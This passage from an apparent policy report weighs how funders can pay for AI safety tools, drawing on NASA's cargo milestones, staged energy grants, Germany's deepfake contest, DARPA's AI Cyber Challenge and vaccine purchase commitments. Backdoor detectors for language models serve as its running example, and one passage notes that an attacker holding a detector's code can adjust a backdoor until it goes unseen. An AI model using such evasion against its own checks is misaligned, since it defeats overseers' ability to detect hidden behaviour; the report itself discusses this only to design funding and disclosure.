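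NASA had spent $32.1 million on Rocketplane Kistler, about 16% of the original award, and lost around 18 months finding a second supplier. It limited the loss by putting financing milestones near the start. Its investment adviser had told the team that a company's ability to raise money mattered even more than its technical ability. The early milestones therefore tested for the risk NASA feared most, and Hackler calls them an "exit ramp".

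The company blamed NASA for part of the failure, saying that investors held back because NASA would not guarantee to buy flights and because in April 2007 NASA extended its contract with the Russian space agency by $719 million. The American mortgage crisis began while the company was still looking for money. A funder that sets a milestone should check whether its own decisions could stop the team from reaching it.

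SpaceX completed all its milestones. The payments in its original agreement, as Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues (2013), in *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned*, list them, fall into these groups:

| Kind of milestone | Number | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| Management plan and design reviews | 9 | $176 million |
| Raising private money | 3 | $30 million |
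| Engine tests | 2 | $28 million |
| Flight readiness reviews | 3 | $15 million |
| Demonstration flights | 3 | $15 million |
| Delivered equipment and a cargo demonstration | 2 | $14 million |

Under NASA's payment schedule, SpaceX received $23.1 million for its management plan and was due only $5 million for each demonstration flight. It would have collected $248 million, or 89% of the total, before the first flight. SpaceX had strong reasons to fly besides these payments. From December 2008 it held a separate $1.6 billion contract for 12 resupply missions, and it could sell launches to other customers. An AI safety team usually has no such customers, so it would have little reason to finish if a foundation copied NASA's schedule.

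The design reviews were also stricter than most progress reports. NASA's experts sometimes raised as many as 600 comments on the designs. Staff filtered these before sending them to the company. A review took from a few weeks to just over two months. A one-year safety project would not have time for three reviews of that length, which is another reason to prefer automatic tests. NASA paid for a demonstration flight only after its experts had examined the flight data. NASA still had less control than under an ordinary contract, and the House Science Committee (2011) noted that senior officials had told its staff they were getting less detail than expected.

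Fixed payments kept NASA's costs down but did not make the companies finish on time. *Commercial Cargo* (2013), an audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General, found that SpaceX and Orbital had paid more than half of the development costs themselves. Both had promised to demonstrate deliveries within three years. SpaceX took almost six and Orbital more than five and a half, about as long as NASA officials said such projects usually take. A safety funder that needs results soon could reduce an instalment for each month of delay.

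The auditors also criticised NASA's payments to Orbital under the separate resupply contract. Orbital was on course to receive up to 70% of the money for six missions before it had flown a demonstration to the station. NASA was slow to postpone payments as the launch dates kept slipping, and the auditors thought it had paid about $150 million too early. NASA replied that waiting to build the hardware would have been riskier. It did tie payment for the sixth mission to the first test flight of Orbital's rocket, but the auditors wanted it tied to a full demonstration, including the spacecraft's arrival at the station. Similarly, a detector that works on small models has passed a useful test, but a foundation should not release money for deploying it on large models until it has worked on one.

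In December 2010 NASA added milestones worth $118 million to each agreement, mostly for more tests and equipment. Lindenmoyer and colleagues say these additions contributed directly to SpaceX's capsule reaching the station on its first attempt. They also say it would have been hard to predict how much to reserve for such changes. A foundation could keep perhaps a tenth of its budget uncommitted for tests that nobody thought of at the start.

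### Small first grants and large second ones

NASA's programme had only three partners, too few to show how well staged funding works on average. The economist Sabrina Howell studied more than 4,500 firms that applied for small-business research grants from the US Department of Energy between 1995 and 2013. In 2013, a first-stage grant was worth up to $150,000 and paid for about nine months of work to show that an idea was feasible. Firms that had made progress could then apply for up to $1 million over two years.

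Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, so a firm just above the cut-off was much like a firm just below it, except that it got the money. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) compared these firms to estimate the effect of the first grant. The grant increased a firm's later patents, weighted by citations, by about 250%, its revenue by 15% and its number of employees by 19%. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) found that the first grant increased a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%.

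The second grant was almost seven times as large but achieved much less. It doubled citation-weighted patents, but this effect shrank and lost statistical significance when Howell included firms that had won before. She found no significant effect on employment, payroll, revenue or wages. Too few firms applied for the second stage to compare those around a cut-off, so she compared winners with losers directly. If the winners were better firms to begin with, this method would overstate the grant's benefit, which makes the lack of a significant effect on growth more striking.

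Which firms applied may explain part of this. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* (Howell, 2022) reports that almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and that firms with venture capital were especially likely not to apply. The rules did not allow a firm to change its business strategy or to be more than half owned by investors. The second stage therefore lost many of the firms with the best prospects. A safety funder could repeat this mistake by holding a team to its original plan. A team that learns in month four that a different kind of detector works better should be able to spend the remaining money on it. The application should also be short, since applying for one of the energy grants could take one or two employees two months of full-time work.

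The study does not test staging itself, because no group of firms received the whole $1.15 million at once. It suggests that small early grants can be very valuable. The money itself seems to have mattered, and Howell (2017) concludes in *Financing Innovation* that the grants probably did not work by signaling quality to investors. Private investors could then pay for many of the successful projects. Few investors do this for safety research, so second-stage grants may matter more there than they did in energy.

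Patents and revenue are also poor measures of what a safety funder wants. A comparison between applicants misses any benefit to other firms, and Cohen et al. (2026) think these grants produce such benefits.

### Germany's deepfake detectors

SPRIND, Germany's Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, has used staged funding on a problem much closer to AI safety. It ran a 13-month competition for tools that detect AI-generated photos or prevent people from misusing real ones. A jury chose 12 teams from almost 50 applications. Each team could receive up to €350,000 in the first stage, according to SPRIND's *Combating Digital Deception* (2024).

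Thies explains in *SPRIN-D Funke* that the jury met again after seven months to decide which approaches had the most potential for a breakthrough. Seven teams remained in the second stage, which offered each up to €375,000 more. Like DARPA in the AI Cyber Challenge, SPRIND funded teams in stages and cut their number in between. If only those seven received second-stage money, SPRIND paid teams at most €6.8 million, compared with a maximum of €8.7 million if it had kept all 12 to the end. It had planned for slightly more teams and a total budget of about €10 million.

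In November 2025, the jury chose a team led by the film director Christoph Behl as the winner. SPRIND's *Deepfake Detection and Prevention* says the team had the highest recognition rates for both fully generated images and real ones. It does not give the rates or mention a separate prize for the winner.

The jury's question about potential was vaguer than a pass mark and would have been harder for teams to prepare for. But deepfake methods changed during the competition, so a detector might have met a pass mark set in November 2024 by recognising fakes that nobody made any more. A funder can get some of the benefits of both approaches by fixing the pass mark in advance and using newly made images for each test.

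SPRIND's results don't show whether the jury kept the right teams. To find out, a funder could ask every team it drops for a copy of its latest prototype and include these in the final test. If a dropped prototype does better than most of the finalists' prototypes, the milestone was bad. This would cost little and help the funder estimate the 80% and 20% figures that the value of stopping depends on.

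### Do early checks discourage risky research?

Researchers who could lose their funding in month four have a reason to choose a method that will look good by then. Suppose a known method has a 90% chance of passing the first check and leads to a detector worth $1 million to the foundation. A new method has a 40% chance of passing. If the foundation funded the new method to the end regardless of the check, it would have a 30% chance of producing a detector worth $10 million, or $3 million on average. The foundation would prefer the new method, but a researcher who mainly wants to keep her job will choose the known one.

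Gustavo Manso argued in a 2011 paper on motivating innovation that people try new approaches when a funder tolerates early failure and rewards long-run success. Making money depend on an early test discourages them from doing so. His theory also implies that a funder this tolerant will sometimes fund people who are idle.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for the effect in biomedicine by comparing leading scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, with scientists on grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The Howard Hughes awards are generally larger and longer, with fewer constraints. Their holders produced more high-impact papers, but also more low-impact ones, and changed the direction of their research more often. This is the pattern one would expect if the awards encouraged risk-taking. However, Myers and Tham point out that it is hard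 to know which feature of the awards made the difference. The results might be due to the extra money rather than the longer funding period.

Myers and Tham's own survey gives the theory limited support. Longer hypothetical grants made professors slightly more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Many safety researchers have no tenure, so a longer grant alone may not make them bolder. Professors of all ranks also said they would work more slowly on a longer grant, a serious drawback when the funder is in a hurry. Nor did they seem to value extra time much, since they would give up only about $50,000 of a grant for another year.

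A funder can answer part of the objection by paying for informative negative results. The team would then pass the month-four milestone if the detector finds six of the ten backdoors, or if the team shows convincingly that the method doesn't work and publishes the evidence. If the team could do this in three-quarters of the cases where the new method fails, its chance of passing would rise from 40% to 85%, almost as high as for the known method.

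The grant needs to define "convincingly", or idle teams will report that nothing worked. The team should describe its experiment before running it, share the code and test enough models. Four backdoored models would be too few, because a method that finds 30% of backdoors would miss all four about a quarter of the time. It would miss all of them in 20 models less than once in a thousand tries, so a result of zero out of 20 could save the next team several months.

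The foundation also has to decide what a team gets for a negative result. If it pays the next instalment for a method that has failed, it loses the benefit of stopping. If it pays nothing further, the researcher still loses her job, so she will still choose the safe method. Instead, the foundation could let the team spend the money on a new approach with its own early check, or give it a closing payment that covers a few months' salaries. In the ten-project example, closing payments of $40,000 to all seven dropped teams would add $280,000 and raise the cost per success from about $1.5 million to $1.7 million, still well below the $2.5 million for full grants.

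Letting teams propose their own milestones may help too. The US Air Force ran small-business competitions on narrow topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft, and open ones in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Howell and her co-authors found that winning an open competition made it more likely that the military would adopt the technology and that the firm would raise venture capital. Winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on either. Part of the difference arose because the two kinds of competition attracted different firms, but the open awards did better even among firms that had applied to both. This evidence is only indirect, because the Air Force was specifying topics rather than milestones. But a team probably knows better than the foundation which experiment would expose a flaw in its method, so the foundation can ask the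 team to name that experiment in its proposal.

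## Awarding grants after a contest

A contest can help a funder choose which team to support, because it tests many teams on the same problem at about the same time. Milestones help later, when the funder is deciding whether to keep paying a team it has already chosen. After a contest, the funder can give follow-on grants to back the people who did well, whatever they study next, or to turn the winning entry into something others can use. A team can easily deserve one of these grants and not the other. For example, our foundation might pay the makers of a good backdoor detector to study how hidden behavior arises in models, or to write documentation and fix bugs.

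### How far a score predicts later work

Every contest score contains some luck. The hidden models may happen to suit one team's method, or a rival's program may crash on the day. Suppose the average detector scores 60 and the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically fall from the average, is 10. If half of the variation in scores is luck, a team that scores 80 should expect only 70 on a repeat with new models. It was two standard deviations above average and will probably be one above next time. The general rule is:

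**Expected lead on a repeat = lead in the contest × share of variation due to skill**

If 40 teams enter and their scores follow a bell curve, the winner will typically score about 82, the runner-up about 78, and the fifth-placed team about 72. If the same teams competed again, the original winner would average about 71 and the original fifth-placed team about 66. The winner is more skilled than the runner-up only about 61% of the time, so a funder who gives everything to first place is relying on fairly weak evidence.

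The foundation can estimate how much luck affected the scores by running every detector on two separately made sets of hidden models. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, about half the variation in each set is due to luck. Averaging each detector's two scores raises the share due to skill to two-thirds, and adding a third set raises it to three-quarters. Averaging doesn't correct for another kind of luck, where a team had one good idea but won't have another.

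A contest also doesn't test much of what researchers do. Because the foundation chose the question and wrote the test, a high score is weak evidence that a team can choose a good question. A team that excels at raising detection from 80% to 90% may never have asked whether planted backdoors resemble the harmful goals a model might pick up by accident. Before giving such a team an open-ended grant, the foundation could ask for two pages on what the team would study next and what result would make it stop. Reviewers can concentrate on whether the plan is good, since the contest already provides evidence that the team can carry one out.

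Low scores can also mislead. In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Jeff Diecks, who worked with the AI Cyber Challenge teams after the final, describes a system that was among the best at repairing flaws but got no credit for many of its repairs, because a late design change broke the part that submitted them. Another system was good at proving that flaws were real but relied on wrong assumptions about the contest's computers. A funder who looked only at the ranking would have missed both. An expert might need a week or two to read the logs of the top ten entries, which would cost much less than a $1 million grant to the wrong team.

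### What start-up competitions can tell a safety funder

The best evidence on whether contest results predict later success comes from business. Howell (2017), in *Reducing Information Frictions in Venture Capital*, studied 4,328 new companies in 87 American competitions. Founders pitched to panels averaging 17 judges, whose rankings decided who won each round. As in her study of energy grants, she compared companies on either side of the cut-off. She also separated the effect of winning from that of any prize money.

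Winning a round raised a company's chance of getting outside investment by 9 to 13 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 24%. An extra $10,000 in prize money raised the chance by only about one percentage point, and this result was not found in every version of the analysis. Howell concludes that winning helped mainly by certifying a company's quality to investors who had no other easy way to judge it. A judge or the judge's firm invested in only 0.2% of the possible cases, so the effect did not simply come from judges investing in their own favourites.

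The judges' rankings also predicted which companies would survive, hire people and raise money, even in competitions where founders never learned their rank. Scores for the team best predicted early success, but only scores for the technology or product predicted whether a company would eventually be bought or listed on a stock exchange. A safety funder should therefore record separate scores for the people, the method and the result, not just a total.

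The energy study found nearly the opposite: the money helped, and the signal to investors probably didn't. The results may differ because the companies had to build different things. The effect of winning a competition came from internet and software companies, which can make a prototype cheaply, while an energy company may need $150,000 before it has anything to show. If so, recognition might be enough for a safety team that works on small models, but a team that has to train large ones would still need a grant.

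Recognition also helps only if there are funders to show it to. A winning start-up can approach hundreds of investors, but a winning safety team has perhaps a dozen funders. If those funders agreed to read each other's contest results, a prize from one might save the others some staff time, which they are short of. The competitions in the study were not a random sample, and the companies were probably not the very best, since those can find investors without entering. The study also didn't measure research quality.

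### Amazon's returning winners

Amazon's contest on the safety of coding assistants is a small example closer to AI safety. For 2026, Amazon again selected at least three of the teams that won prizes in 2025, including AlquistCoder and both champions (Amazon, 2026).

Every team had to apply again, so the 2025 winners did not get this funding automatically. Amazon does not say how much the 2025 results counted, and teams good enough to win would probably have written strong applications anyway. But the new $250,000 for each team works much like a follow-on grant, and the 2026 contest will help test whether the 2025 results predict later performance. If the returning winners do well on the harder 2026 task, that would suggest their skill carries over to new problems. The evidence would be weak even if they all win prizes again, because there are so few of them and their extra year of experience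 with Amazon's models would explain part of their success.

That experience is also a reason for caution. If past winners keep getting funded places, they gain equipment and practice that newcomers lack, so the funder may learn less about ability from later contests. Reserving a few places for teams that have never taken part would help.

### What happened to the AI Cyber Challenge's systems

After the AI Cyber Challenge's final in August 2025, the organisers added $1.4 million to bring the seven finalists' systems into important real software. DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) explains that each finalist could earn up to $200,000 in steps of $10,000.

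According to Cybersecurity Dive, DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals, followed how they dealt with each project's maintainers, and capped payment at $10,000 per project. A team had to help at least 20 projects to earn the full amount. When the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite. DARPA had paid out $830,000, an average of $10,000 per vulnerability, and had $570,000 left over.

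This was good value for the software involved, but the money paid for repairs, which the teams could make by running their own systems. Nobody was paid to make a system that a stranger could run. The cap also encouraged teams to move quickly from one project to the next, when the hardest customers needed patience. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators did not understand how the tools would fit their equipment, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others wanted help but could not get permission.

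### Published code that few people could run

DARPA required finalists to publish their code, and all seven had done so by late September. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows four systems released on the day of the awards and gives release dates for the other three within the next few weeks.

More than half a year after the contest, however, Chin, Kim and colleagues, in *OSS-CRS*, reported that all seven remained "largely unusable outside their original teams". Their paper comes mainly from Georgia Tech, home of the winning Team Atlanta. They read the published code and found three obstacles:

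- **Dependence on the contest's cloud.** The systems expected a particular set-up on Microsoft's cloud, which the organisers closed after the final. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage.
- **Duplicated plumbing.** Each team had written its own software for tasks such as tracking what it spent on language models, and each would have to keep updating it.
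- **Parts that do not come apart.** Nobody could combine one team's bug-finder with another's repair tool without rebuilding one of them.

"Largely unusable" is a little harsh. The paper's comparison shows that three teams had released standalone versions and a fourth had written a guide to running its system locally. Trail of Bits had a version that runs on a laptop. Chin and colleagues were also introducing their own framework to solve the problem. But the winning system, presumably the one DARPA most wanted people to use, could not examine a new program without its original cloud infrastructure.

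Teams could meet DARPA's condition by uploading files. Our foundation could set a better one by withholding the last part of the prize until an engineer from outside the team has installed the detector on an ordinary rented machine, using only its written instructions, and reproduced its scores on ten models. The team would then have to think about portability while building the detector, when problems are much easier to fix.

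### Who looks after the tools now

Georgia Tech's OSS-CRS framework lets people run the contest systems on their own computers, limit what each one spends, and combine parts from different teams. It works with any program packaged for OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service, which covers more than 1,000 open-source projects. In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, accepted OSS-CRS as an early-stage "sandbox" project. Georgia Tech (2026) says this brings mentorship, regular meetings and publicity. These are useful, but none of them pays for a programmer to answer users' questions.

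According to Woeste in *Hack to the Future*, OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain, the fourth-place system, and has accepted a third tool. Theori sells access to its system, while Trail of Bits works mostly on open-source software and says selling its tool would fundamentally change the company. Representatives of the three winners told CyberScoop that they planned to spend most of their prize money on developing the technology further or finding ways to sell it. Their $8.5 million in final prizes therefore worked somewhat like a follow-on grant, six times as large as the official integration money and with no conditions on spending.

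The teams have gone on finding flaws since the contest:

| Team | Place in the final | Flaws reported since | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | First | 25 in 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
| FuzzingBrain | Fourth | 62 in 26 projects | 43 confirmed, 36 patched |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Below fourth | 12 in and around the Linux kernel, 10 elsewhere | Maintainers accepted some repairs |

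These counts, most of which Woeste collected, don't compare the teams fairly, because the teams chose different software and nobody has published how much time or computing each one used. Still, the fourth-placed team, which received nothing from the final prizes, has reported more than twice as many flaws as are counted here for the winner. A follow-on grant for the winner alone would have excluded that team.

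In nearly all these cases, the team that built the system ran it on someone else's software. Maintainers have accepted the resulting repairs, but accounts of maintainers or infrastructure companies running the systems themselves are hard to find. If adoption means that outsiders use the systems without their makers, the contest had achieved little of it a year later.

### The work left for other people

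Using a contest entry also creates work for the people who receive its results. Maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers, and they already get more reports from AI tools than they can read. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers.

The AI Cyber Challenge's organisers tried to avoid adding to this. OpenSSF brought in a specialist non-profit, which chose a security company to check the real flaws from the contest before anyone told the maintainers. The company reproduced all 27 candidates. Some did not matter, because the maintainers had already changed the code or because the project did not regard that kind of crash as a security problem. Several projects disliked being sent an AI-written repair as the first contact, so the group now suggests describing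 the problem first and attaching the repair for consideration.

Automatic checks don't remove the need for this labour. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the OSS-CRS researchers read 630 AI-generated repairs by hand and found that 20 to 40% were wrong although they had passed every automatic test. A funder who paid for each repair that passed would have wasted a good part of the money. Paying when a maintainer accepts the repair is safer, provided somebody also pays for the maintainer's time. For our detector, the equivalent would be paying AI developers' security staff to investigate its alarms.

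AI companies now offer similar services. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a programme with Trail of Bits in which security engineers review AI findings and help to repair them. Trail of Bits was well established long before it placed second in the contest, so that result may have had little to do with the partnership. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that by 25 October the programme had 1,995 findings in 68 projects and 679 written repairs, of which maintainers had accepted 466. The other 1,316 findings still had no repair. Anthropic launched free scans for established open-source projects in the same month. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that testers in an early trial judged only one of 97 serious findings invalid, although 11 others were duplicates.

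A funder planning two years of support for a contest entry should therefore ask whether a company will soon release something better for free. According to Trail of Bits, the contest tools for bug-finding are still cheaper to run on large programs. The case for maintaining an independent version is stronger for safety tools, because a government or customer checking a company's model for a backdoor may not want to rely on that company's own detector.

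### When the winner should also get the contract

The team that invents a detector may not be the best one to maintain it. A university group could have the cleverest method, while a software company could package it for half the price. The foundation may overpay if it always hires the inventor, but always hiring the cheapest supplier gives up a way of rewarding the inventor.

*Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2017) analyzes how a buyer should use prizes and contracts to encourage innovation. In the model, an innovator first puts in effort that the buyer cannot see, and more effort makes a valuable result more likely. Several firms, including the innovator, could then carry out the follow-on project, and each privately knows its own cost. The buyer can measure the result's value before awarding the contract.

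If the buyer knew everyone's costs, the answer would be simple: hire the cheapest firm, pay it exactly its cost, and reward a good innovation with cash. But when costs are private, the buyer has to pay the chosen firm more than its cost, since otherwise a cheap firm would pretend to be expensive. Somebody is going to receive this extra profit, so it might as well go to an innovator who has earned it. The best policy therefore depends on the value of the innovation:

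- **Low value.** The buyer should make it harder for the innovator to win the contract, because giving it a profit would reward poor work.
- **Higher value.** The buyer should favour the innovator, even over a somewhat cheaper rival.
- **Very high value.** The buyer should favour the innovator still more and add a cash prize.

In one of the paper's examples, two firms each have a cost between zero and, in our terms, $1 million. If the detector is worth $250,000, its inventor should get the contract only if the inventor's cost is less than half the rival's. If the detector is worth about $583,000, the inventor can win with a cost up to one and a half times the rival's. At $800,000, the inventor can win with a cost up to twice the rival's and also receives cash. The exact figures depend on how much the buyer needs to encourage effort. Cash becomes more important when many similar firms could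 do the work, because competition then leaves little profit in the contract. When the model includes several innovators and a cash prize, one innovator gets the whole prize.

Some governments already favor companies that proposed a project or built its prototype when awarding the later work. In Chile, companies that had proposed airport projects received bonuses of 10 or 20 percentage points of the allowed score when they bid to carry them out. The US Department of Defense can give the maker of a successful prototype a production contract without a new competition, if it originally chose the maker competitively. Our foundation could invite bids to maintain the winning detector and treat the inventor's bid as 20% lower than it is. An inventor bidding $480,000 would then beat a software company bidding $420,000, because the foundation would count the inventor's bid as $384,000.

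The model fits safety tools in assuming that the innovator cannot earn money by selling the invention. It fits less well in assuming that the buyer can measure the value beforehand, because the foundation cannot tell from a high score on hidden models how useful AI developers will find the detector. A grant that only reimburses salaries leaves no profit, so in the model it would not motivate anyone. Real researchers may still value such a grant if it lets them continue work they care about, but a university group that hates maintaining software will see the grant as a chore.

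### Setting the terms of the grant

Teams work harder for a follow-on grant if winning guarantees it. In the single-team model from earlier in the report, a $500,000 prize was just enough to make effort worthwhile. If winning also brings a guaranteed grant that the team values at $200,000, the foundation can cut the prize to $300,000. If the team thinks winning would give it only an even chance of the grant, the prize must be $400,000. But a guarantee commits the foundation to funding the winner before it has seen a plan, and half of the winner's lead may be due to luck.

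A reasonable compromise is to guarantee a small grant and decide on a large one later. Each of the top three teams might automatically get $100,000 for three or four months, and could then apply for up to $1 million with a short proposal. The small grant would keep the team together while the foundation reads the proposals. Amazon's teams had a longer wait, from the final in June 2025 to the start of the next contest in February 2026, which is enough time for students to graduate and engineers to take other jobs.

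A grant's size and duration should depend on its purpose. Making a detector portable might take two engineers six months, or $200,000 at an assumed $200,000 a year each. This happens to equal DARPA's limit per team, but the foundation would pay it for installation by outsiders rather than for each backdoor found. The foundation could then fund maintenance a year at a time, renewing only if people outside the team are using the tool. A grant for new research should last longer and let the team abandon the winning method, since the foundation is backing the team's judgement.

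The foundation will usually want a tool's code to be open, but it should specify what has to stay open. Theori, for example, released the system it entered in the contest and could still build a business on its technology. That seems fair, because a company with paying customers has a reason to keep improving its product. If the foundation pays for later improvements, it can ask for those to be open too. An attacker who has a backdoor detector's code can keep adjusting a backdoor until the detector misses it, so the foundation could publish the method and the main program but give the latest test settings only to AI developers and trusted testers.

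Runners-up should normally be eligible for grants. With 40 entrants and scores that are half luck, the top five teams would average about eight points above the field if the contest were repeated, compared with 11 for the winner alone. By spreading its money, the foundation gives up little expected skill and gains several different approaches. Howell found that winning a final round helped most when the company received no cash prize, perhaps because the top companies could attract investors anyway. A safety team that has just won $1 million and has three job offers from AI companies may also be able to find support without a grant.

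The foundation's feedback to the teams it doesn't fund also matters. Howell (2017) found, in an earlier draft of *Learning from Feedback*, that telling founders they had ranked poorly made them about 26% more likely to abandon their company. This can help founders whose idea is bad. But a team that placed tenth because its software crashed should be told about the crash as well as its rank, so that it doesn't give up a method that works.

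## Promising in advance to buy a safety tool

Under an advance market commitment (AMC), the funder pays only as people buy the product, so the developer's income depends on customers. In the AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, no team lost money when outsiders found its system hard to run.

### The terms of the promise

Suppose our foundation now wants a verification device, which a data-centre company would install to show outsiders what its AI chips are doing. Before anyone has built one, the foundation writes a specification and appoints a committee to decide whether a device meets it. The foundation promises a fixed subsidy for each device sold, up to a maximum number, and the data-centre company pays the rest of the price. In return, the device's developer accepts a limit on what it can charge once the subsidies run out. The contract is binding, and the foundation puts the money in escrow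 so that it can't spend it on something else.

The promise has to be binding because of what economists call the hold-up problem. Once a developer has spent $12 million on research, it can't recover the money by refusing to sell. Large buyers know this and can push the price down to little more than the cost of making each device. A developer who sees this coming may never start. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, calculate the smallest fund that would get the research done:

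**Fund = (research cost − profit expected without the AMC) ÷ share of the fund the firm keeps**

The firm keeps only a share of the fund because the purchaser continues to bargain over the price after making the promise. Suppose research costs $12 million, the firm would earn $3 million from sales anyway, and it keeps three-quarters of the fund. The fund then has to be $12 million to cover the $9 million gap. This calculation assumes that the research is certain to succeed.

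The main difference from a prize is that the buyer also pays. A specification can't list everything that might be wrong with a device, which might pass every test but overheat the servers or need a technician every week. A prize would oblige the foundation to pay for such a device anyway. Under an AMC, the foundation would pay nothing, because data-centre companies would refuse to spend their own money on it. Kremer and colleagues call the buyer's payment a "kill switch" and find that even a tiny payment can work in their model, because buyers won't pay anything for a useless product.

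### A $28 million pledge for a verification device

Suppose the device costs $12 million to develop and $5,000 to make, has a 50% chance of working, and sells for $4,000. The developer loses $1,000 on each sale before any subsidy. Because the device fails half the time, the developer needs to earn $24 million when it works to recover the development cost on average. With 4,000 sales, that is $6,000 per device, so the developer breaks even with a subsidy of $7,000, which also covers the $1,000 loss. The foundation must pledge $28 million but pays only if the device works, so its average cost is $14 million.

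A $24 million prize for a working prototype would be worth as much to the developer as the AMC and would cost the foundation $12 million on average. The AMC costs $2 million more because it also covers the $1,000 loss on each device. For the extra money, the foundation gets 4,000 devices in data centres, and their owners have paid $16 million towards them.

The developer now depends on sales as well as its research. If only 1,000 companies order one device each, it earns $6 million from a working device and loses $9 million on average. The foundation could raise the subsidy to $25,000, which would let the developer break even on 1,000 sales, or it could pay more for the first devices than for later ones.

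| Subsidy per device | Devices sold if it works | Foundation pays if it works | Developer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | 4,000 | $28 million | $0 |
| $7,000 | 1,000 | $7 million | −$9 million |
| $25,000 | 1,000 | $25 million | $0 |
| $22,000 for the first 1,000, then $2,000 | 4,000 | $28 million | $0 |
| $22,000 for the first 1,000, then $2,000 | 1,000 | $22 million | −$1.5 million |

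Paying more for the first devices protects the developer without raising the $28 million pledge. But the foundation could then spend $22 million on a device that most data centres don't want, which is the kind of waste an AMC is meant to prevent.

The foundation would also have to set the limit on later prices above the cost of production, at perhaps $5,500, unless it expected that cost to fall. If the limit were $4,000, the developer would lose $1,000 on every device after the subsidy ended, and would stop making them.

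A promise of $7,000 per device also gives the developer little reason to hurry. If it has no competitors, it can build a small factory, sell 400 devices a year and still collect the full $28 million after ten years. In Kremer and colleagues' model, a temporary subsidy of this kind does not lead a monopolist to build a larger factory if the unspent money earns interest for the fund. Letting the fund lose value over time works better, and giving each supplier a share of the money based on how much it commits to supply works better still. A stricter contract would pay only for a stated quantity. The US government's 2020 agreement with Pfizer was similar and promised about $2 billion for the first 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine.

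The foundation might also want two developers, in case one fails. Suppose each has an independent 50% chance of success, and they split the 4,000 sales if both succeed. A successful developer would then sell 3,000 devices on average, so the break-even subsidy rises to $9,000 and the pledge to $36 million. The chance of getting at least one working device rises from 50% to 75%, but the foundation's average cost nearly doubles, from $14 million to $27 million.

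### Vaccines that were already close to market

Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged the $1.5 billion for the vaccine AMC in 2007, when the bacterium pneumococcus was killing more than 700,000 young children a year. Italy promised the most, $635 million, and Britain promised $485 million. Gavi, an international organisation that funds vaccines for poorer countries, launched the AMC in 2009. According to Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works*, the World Bank held the donors' payments and an independent committee decided whether each vaccine met the specification.

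A manufacturer had to commit to supplying a share of 200 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it received the same share of the $1.5 billion. For example, a company that promised 50 million doses a year was entitled to $375 million, which Gavi paid as an extra $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of its doses. The company received up to $7 a dose at first and up to $3.50 afterwards. Gavi paid most of the $3.50, and the country using the vaccine contributed.

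Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year in the first round and expanded as Gavi asked for more. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were receiving the vaccine. By 2020, the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

Nobody knows how many of those children would have received the vaccine without the AMC. Kremer and colleagues roughly compared it with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. At the slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. But the two vaccines differ in more than how Gavi paid for them, and the three authors had helped design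 the AMC. *Unjournal evals Advance Market Commitments*, an introduction to an outside review, notes that the paper was not fully peer-reviewed and calls its impact estimates rough calculations.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, objected that the donors had paid for vaccines that already existed or nearly did. GSK and Pfizer, which received most of the money, had vaccines "at the brink of market entry" when the AMC began (MSF, 2020). MSF (2020) also criticised the price, arguing that the designers knew too little about production costs and that a lower ceiling might still have attracted both companies. The two companies' prices had fallen by only about 15% in a decade.

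The reply to the first objection is that the donors were paying for factories. Gavi's announcement described the aim as "late-stage development and manufacture", according to IP-Watch's *Gavi, Gates Deploy Industry-Favoured Incentive for Vaccines to Poor Countries* (2009). A company with a finished vaccine may still build too little capacity for countries that can't pay much. On price, Kremer and colleagues argue that paying too much wastes some money, but paying too little could leave children without a vaccine. Under their assumptions, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price. They also concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less.

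Competition eventually lowered the price. In June 2020 the Serum Institute of India agreed to supply its own vaccine at $2 a dose, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020). Gavi had reserved part of the fund for later entrants. This may have encouraged the institute to enter, although the institute had also received substantial grants.

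The donors' reply on factories is convincing, but it means the vaccine AMC is weak evidence that a promise to buy can get something invented. Kremer and Glennerster first proposed AMCs in 2004 for diseases such as malaria, where companies still had most of the research to do. Politicians who want a success while they are in office may prefer an easier target, and companies with a nearly finished product lobby harder than companies with an early idea. A safety funder could expect similar lobbying from firms that already sell AI testing tools, including pressure to write the specification around their products.

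### Buying carbon removal

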